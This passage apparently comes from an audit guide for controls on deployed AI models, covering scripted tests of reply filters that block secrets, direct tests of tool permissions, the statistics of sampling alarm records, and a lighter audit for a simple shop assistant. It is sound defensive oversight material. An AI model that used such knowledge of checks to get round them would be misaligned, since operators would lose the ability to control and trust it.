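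The test of reply checks uses a script in place of the model because a good model will refuse most requests for a secret, and a refusal doesn't show whether the check works. With the script, the auditor can find out in minutes whether ordinary code would block a reply containing the secret. The direct tool call likewise tests permissions without the model. These tests show only that a control operates as designed, so they don't replace the bank's own attack test.

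Sampling limits what an auditor can conclude from records. If staff dealt properly with all 25 alarms in a random sample, up to about 11% of all alarms could still have gone unanswered, by the same arithmetic as for test attacks that never succeed. A sample of 60 without a failure lowers that figure to about 5%. For permissions and other checks in code, an auditor learns more from a few well-chosen cases than from a large random sample, because the code handles every case of the same kind the same way.

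An operator with a simpler assistant can skip most of the table. If the furniture shop's assistant has no tools or memory and reads only the shop's own pages, the auditor needs only the list of sources, the checks on replies, the record of the conversation and the quotas. The shop should go through the full table again before it lets the assistant handle refunds.
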